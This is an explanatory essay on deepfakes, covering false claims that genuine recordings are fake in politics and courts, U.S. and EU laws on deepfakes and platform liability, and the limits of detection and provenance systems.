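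A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. This kind of education could reduce the liar's dividend if it also helped people recognise genuine recordings. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recommended teaching the public about AI but conceded that publicity about deepfakes can itself increase distrust.

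People's existing loyalties may matter more than education. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020, in which people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence. Political views also affect how people judge actual deepfakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines 106 popular comments on an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, and finds that commenters generally distrusted it, but mostly because it didn't fit their politics.

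### Denials in politics

The tactic is older than deepfakes. In early 2017, before the word existed, Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, claimed that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes". Experts had confirmed that the recordings were genuine, according to Schiff and colleagues. Fouts won re-election in 2019, but this doesn't show that the denial saved his career.

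A clearer case came in September 2025, after a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window of the White House. President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already indicated that it was real and showed a contractor at work. His denial did not convince the press, but the video was hardly scandalous. Trump also said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

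After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, objected that he didn't say which images he meant. He may well have been right about some of them, but without that detail outsiders can't check his claim or tell whether he was lying. The claim may also lead people to doubt genuine footage of the same events.

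### Deepfake claims in court

Courts offer a better test because a judge can demand reasons for a denial. In the best-known example, the family of Walter Huang sued Tesla after he died in a 2018 crash while his car was on Autopilot. The family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements, including a 2016 interview in which he said Teslas could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many famous people, he was the subject of many deepfakes.

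Tesla's lawyers didn't claim to have found any sign of forgery, and Musk had given the interview in front of a conference audience. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument that the recordings might be fake deeply troubling, because it would let famous people disown anything they said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Tesla settled the case a year later, just before the trial, so no jury considered the recordings.

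Other American judges have reacted similarly. Diamantis and colleagues cite an Illinois appeal court that in 2020 refused to treat all recordings as suspect merely because people can now manipulate them. In a New York case in 2024, a party argued that videos deserved little weight because they "could be 'deepfakes'", but the court gave them great weight because clear evidence showed that they were reliable. These rulings are encouraging, but published opinions are a biased sample. If a false claim of fakery persuades a jury to acquit, the prosecution can't appeal, so there may be no opinion.

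To show why courts can cope even with undetectable fakes, Diamantis and colleagues imagine a dispute over a car crash that a stranger happened to record while filming her dog. She testifies that the video is hers, and the original is still on her phone. Software could have produced the same footage, but she has no reason to fake it and lie under oath, so the possibility of forgery alone is a poor reason to exclude the video. In terms of the Bayesian example, her testimony restores much of the confidence that the existence of deepfakes took away.

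They don't even regard growing scepticism among jurors as a problem. They argue that if the public comes to trust video less, jurors should bring that distrust to court, as they do their other life experience. This is persuasive when the distrust is warranted, but less so when alarming news coverage has made jurors more suspicious than the evidence justifies, as the experiments on warnings suggest can happen.

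The stranger with the dog is also an unusually good witness. Footage of a war crime may come from an anonymous account, and whoever filmed it may be dead or afraid to testify. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) adds that a commander at the International Criminal Court might claim that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can delay the trial and force the other side to pay for experts.

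American courts apply a fairly low standard of authenticity. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The law professor Rebecca Delfino has proposed that judges alone should decide whether a recording is authentic and then tell jurors not to question that decision. She would also let courts punish lawyers who call evidence fake in bad faith. Her plan would stop lawyers from exploiting jurors' doubts, but if a judge mistook a fake for a real recording, the jury could not correct the error.

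The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a narrower change, Rule 901(c). A party who called an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. That August it did publish a proposed Rule 707, but that rule concerns the reliability of machine-generated evidence, such as the output of an analytical program, not whether a recording is a deepfake.

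Rule 901(c) would directly address the liar's dividend, because a bare denial would no longer be enough to start an inquiry. But it would also make it harder for an innocent person to challenge a convincing fake, since they might have little evidence beyond their own word that the event never happened.

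## What the law and technology could do

Rules of evidence help only once a dispute reaches court. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron gave more space to laws that might deter people from making and spreading harmful fakes, and to technology that might expose the fakes. They didn't think any single remedy would be enough.

### The case against a ban

Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deepfakes partly because it would prohibit beneficial uses of the technology and routine edits that make a recording clearer. Legislators could narrow the ban by requiring proof that the maker meant to deceive and caused serious harm. Chesney and Citron thought even a narrower ban was risky, because officials would have to judge the maker's intentions. A prosecutor could charge someone who parodied the president and ignore a similar parody of the president's opponent.

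A general ban would probably also be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. No opinion won a majority. Four justices held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, though the government may punish lies intended to cause a "legally cognizable harm". Two others would have allowed laws against harmful lies if those laws didn't do disproportionate damage to free speech. The three dissenters would have denied protection to false statements of fact that do harm and serve no legitimate purpose.

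All nine justices therefore accepted some rules against harmful lies. Chesney and Citron concluded that a sweeping ban on deepfakes would fail but that narrower laws could survive, such as those against using deepfakes for fraud, blackmail or the defamation of private people. They were also fairly hopeful about laws against impersonating officials and candidates, because these concern who is speaking, not whether the message is true.

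Chesney and Citron returned to the subject in their foreword to a *Maryland Law Review* symposium that Citron had organised. The foreword's subtitle lists free expression among the things deepfakes challenge. In their symposium paper, *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, Franks and Waldman (2019) argued that failing to regulate deepfake pornography damages free speech more than regulating it would.

Franks and Waldman were answering civil libertarians, who generally hold that truth wins in open debate, that the best reply to bad speech is more speech, and that governments end up using speech laws against minorities. They replied that false stories often drown out true ones, and that a woman shown in a realistic fake sex video has no argument to rebut. The fake silences her because she may stop posting pictures or leave social media altogether. They accepted that governments had often used speech laws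 against minorities, but pointed out that online mobs also silence people when the law does nothing.

This argument is convincing for sexual deepfakes, which humiliate their victims even when every viewer knows they are fake. It is less convincing for political ones, because a candidate can respond to a false recording and the danger of partisan prosecution is greater. Chesney and Citron also wanted narrow laws against harmful deepfakes, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

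### Suing the people who make them

A victim who wants to sue over a deepfake must first find the person responsible. The file may hold no clue about who made it, and a careful distributor can post it through Tor, software that hides a user's internet address. American courts may have no power over a defendant abroad, and a defendant with no money may not be worth the cost of a lawsuit. Suing can also make the injury worse by publicising the fake, unless the court lets the victim use a pseudonym.

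Chesney and Citron thought three claims best suited a victim who could find the maker and bring them to court. For defamation, a private person may need to show only that the maker was careless about the truth, but a public figure must prove that the maker knew the recording was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. "False light" covers giving the public a harmful false impression of someone. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires "extreme and outrageous conduct", and most fake sex videos would probably qualify.

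Other claims have gaps. A victim can use copyright law if the forger worked from a photograph the victim took, such as a selfie, but the forger may argue fair use. The right of publicity applies to people who exploit someone's likeness for commercial gain, which few abusive ex-partners do. Even the main privacy claims fit badly, because a fake made from public photographs reveals no private fact and its maker has not intruded anywhere.

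### Conditional protection for platforms

Because the people who make deepfakes are hard to sue, Chesney and Citron turned to the websites that host the fakes. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. Congress passed it to encourage websites to remove offensive material. A court had held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's comments because it had tried to moderate its message boards, which gave other companies a reason not to moderate theirs.

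Judges have since applied Section 230's immunity to companies that did very little to stop abuse. Michael Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after someone impersonated him there, shared nude images of him and gave out his address. More than 1,000 men came to his home expecting sex. Grindr didn't act on his many complaints, but the courts dismissed his case.

Chesney and Citron proposed making the protection conditional. The idea came from an earlier article by Citron and Benjamin Wittes. With the safeguards that Chesney and Citron suggested, a case would go roughly like this:

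1. The victim tells the platform about the fake and gives it a fixed period to respond.
2. If the victim then sues, the platform must show that it has taken "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal use of its service.
3. A platform that shows this keeps its immunity, even though this fake got through.
4. A platform that can't show it loses the immunity but not necessarily the case. The victim still has to prove defamation or another claim, and the law caps the damages.

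What counts as reasonable would depend on the platform's size and the available technology, so courts would expect more as detection improved. A social network with millions of posts a day couldn't review every complaint within a day or two, but it might be able to block copies of content it had already found to be illegal.

The main objection is that platforms would remove too much. A company that isn't sure what a jury will consider reasonable can protect itself by deleting anything that draws a complaint. To address this, Chesney and Citron suggested a sunset clause in addition to the notice period and the cap on damages, so that the change would expire unless Congress renewed it. Platforms would meanwhile have to report what they removed, so that Congress could see whether they were censoring lawful speech. They also wanted a federal law against suits meant to silence critics, usually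 called an anti-SLAPP law.

An anti-SLAPP law would discourage abusive lawsuits but not abusive complaints to platforms. A politician caught on video could report the recording as a deepfake and hope that a cautious platform would delete it. Chesney and Citron foresaw such false reports and urged platforms to tell users when they remove a post and let them challenge the decision. They presented this as good practice for companies, but it would have been better as a condition of immunity.

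They expected less from criminal law and federal agencies. The federal cyberstalking statute allows up to five years in prison, but local police often lack the training to investigate online abuse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and the Federal Election Commission mostly regulates who pays for campaign advertising, not whether it is true. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no apparent authority over social media posts, but in February 2024 it ruled that telephone law's restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices.

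### What legislators enacted

Texas passed one of the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019. The law made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to create a deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The 30-day window is suited to last-minute fakes, but the law as passed covered only video, so it would not have applied to an audio clip like the one in Slovakia.

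In 2024 California passed two laws that went further. One banned certain deceptive election content and required even parodies to carry a prominent label. The other required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued, as did Elon Musk's company X. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down the first law under the First Amendment and the second because it conflicted with Section 230.

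Both rulings fit Chesney and Citron's earlier warnings that laws against election lies tend to fail and that a broad ban would threaten parody. The decision on platforms suggests that only Congress can make the change they wanted, because states can't override a federal immunity.

Congress has instead legislated on intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal requirement, and Newsroom America reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month.

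The Act resembles the notice procedure in Chesney and Citron's proposal, but it has no general test of whether a platform took reasonable steps, and it leaves Section 230 in place. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, while those that leave up an unlawful image risk a penalty, so platforms have a reason to delete material before checking whether it is unlawful. The Act gives users no right to contest the removal of their posts.

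In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, the forensics researcher Hany Farid, who helped with early versions of the law, called the final one "terrible". He objected that it doesn't hold the makers of "nudify" apps accountable and has no penalty for false reports. He also called the 48-hour deadline for removal ridiculous, since online "everything happens in the first 90 seconds". He is right that the deadline is far too slow for a fake released on the eve of an election, but an intimate image can keep circulating for years, so removing it after two days still helps the victim.

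The DEFIANCE Act would address several obstacles to suing the makers of deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes could sue in federal court for fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was tied to assault, stalking or harassment. Courts could let plaintiffs use a pseudonym, could seal the filings and could make losing defendants pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence. But a victim would still have to find the maker, and the bill creates no liability for platforms, as Riverfront Times reported in *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*.

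The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over the many AI-generated sexual images on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The bill had stalled in the House by November, when Paris Hilton came to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

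Another bill would cover far more than sexual images. It would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill cleared the committee in June 2026, although a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. They have reason to worry, because the bill could force platforms to remove parodies of politicians, few of whom would license them.

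Some legislators now target the tools rather than the images. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick, a technology writer, condemned the apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad". Chesney and Citron's argument that bans would block harmless uses is weaker against a ban on apps built to undress people in photographs, which have few such uses, than against a law that also covers general image editors.

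xAI's position also differs from that of the platforms Chesney and Citron had in mind, because it supplies the tool that makes the images. Farid argued that Section 230 most likely doesn't protect a company from claims over what its own AI generates, since no user wrote it. If courts agree, victims could sue some AI companies without any change to the statute.

The European Union's AI Act, which does not have to satisfy the First Amendment, requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. It also requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. A ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It is too early to judge the ban's effects.

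### How much the papers influenced the laws

The best-documented connections are through Citron. Farid told Scientific American that he had worked on the early TAKE IT DOWN drafts with Citron and Mary Anne Franks, Waldman's co-author. Citron also testified about deepfakes to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, and about Section 230 at a House Energy and Commerce hearing that October. But Citron and Franks were campaigning against nonconsensual pornography years before deepfakes appeared, so Citron might well have helped with such a law even if she and Chesney had never written together.

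A Minnesota House committee has the 2018 Lawfare essay by Chesney and Citron in its files, so someone evidently thought legislators should read it. The file doesn't show that the essay changed the wording of a bill or anyone's vote.

Other similarities are weaker evidence. Texas passed its law less than a year after the draft article appeared, and Chesney worked near the state Capitol, but he and Citron doubted that criminal law would protect elections. The damages and pseudonyms in the DEFIANCE Act would help with problems they described, but lawyers for abuse victims already knew about those problems. Congress hasn't adopted conditional immunity for platforms, the proposal most distinctively associated with the article.

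### Can anyone detect a deepfake?

Chesney and Citron quoted Farid's warning that "we're decades away" from technology that could conclusively tell a real recording from a fake. All three expected forgers to adapt to each new detector.

In July 2026 Farid said he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). KASU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), on the same broadcast, adds that deepfakes now evade tools he created. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* profile that quoted him as saying "I feel like I'm going blind" and reported that he had begun to fail his own tests.

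He told a class at Berkeley that he was still confident in his forensic investigations, but that each one takes time and a fake has most of its effect within about 20 minutes. An expert is therefore much more useful to a court, which has months, than to a newsroom on the night before an election.

Automated detectors are faster than human forensic analysts but less reliable. In a contest that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020, the winning program correctly classified about 65 per cent of the videos it had not seen before. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source programs did far worse on these than on older academic collections. Commercial programs did better but were still less accurate than human analysts.

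Even a much better detector would produce many false warnings on a large platform, because most videos are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 uploads is a deepfake and that a program catches 90 per cent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the real videos. Out of 10,000 uploads, it would correctly flag 90 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine recordings, so about 85 per cent of its warnings would be false. A liar could cite any of these false warnings as evidence that a genuine recording was fake.

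Farid is more optimistic about detecting fakes in live calls. A forger can spend all day perfecting a file but must produce a fake video call in real time, and a detector can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. His company, GetReal, sells software that does this, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. If he is right, such software would help protect officials from private deception, which journalists can't expose.

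In October 2026 Farid estimated that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. An accurate count would require good detection, so the figure is probably more an expert's impression than a measurement. It is too early to judge his forecast of decades, but nothing since 2018 suggests that he was too pessimistic.

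### Proving that a recording is real

The alternative is to authenticate genuine recordings through provenance, which is verifiable information about a recording's origin and edits. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

A camera that follows the standard computes a short digital fingerprint of each picture and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches the picture.

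The mathematics is sound, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the device that made it. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates. Even a camera working as designed can sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

Chesney and Citron predicted that provenance systems would have limited use until one became ubiquitous and the main platforms adopted it, perhaps as a requirement for posting. This prediction has held up well. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA provenance data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A California law passed that year requires large platforms to show users any provenance data they find, starting in January 2027.

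Wider adoption of video signing would help a politician whose staff sign every official video, and it would make those videos harder to falsely deny. It could also hurt witnesses, because viewers who come to expect a signature may dismiss footage from someone whose phone is too old to add one, or from someone who removed the attached data because it could identify them.

### Life logs

Chesney and Citron also predicted that if anyone could make convincing fakes and nobody could reliably expose them, people would want alibis. A company might then sell an immutable life log, a tamper-proof record of a client's movements and words, perhaps with video. When a damaging fake appeared, the company would check it against the record and alert the platforms, under arrangements already in place.

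They expected the first customers to be politicians, celebrities and others who depend on their reputations. Employers might then require logs from their staff, both for protection and to catch misconduct.

Chesney and Citron thought life logs would do profound harm to privacy, including that of everyone the owner meets. As more people kept logs, those who refused would look as if they had something to hide, which the law professor Scott Peppet called the unravelling of privacy. The company providing the logs would own an extraordinary database of human behaviour, and the police would want to search it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a person's past phone location records, and Chesney and Citron thought the same would probably apply to life logs. But a warrant would still give investigators a record of a person's whole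 life, in which they might find unrelated offences or embarrassing facts to use as leverage.

No such alibi service seems to have become established, although much of the technology now exists. Several start-ups have sold wearable devices that record and summarise their owners' conversations. Amazon bought one of these companies, Bee, in 2025, and Meta bought another, Limitless. The devices are marketed as memory and productivity aids, and don't offer certified records or a quick way to alert platforms.

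Demand for life logs may also be smaller than Chesney and Citron expected. A log would do little for the victim of a fake sex video, who suffers even if everyone knows it is false. It can disprove a fake only if the fake is tied to a particular time. A forger could leave the date vague, and the victim would then need a record of every moment when the scene might have happened. A partial log would be much less useful in that case, and a complete one even more intrusive. Even so, a milder form of the privacy danger already exists, because people who wear recording devices for convenience also record whoever is talking to them.
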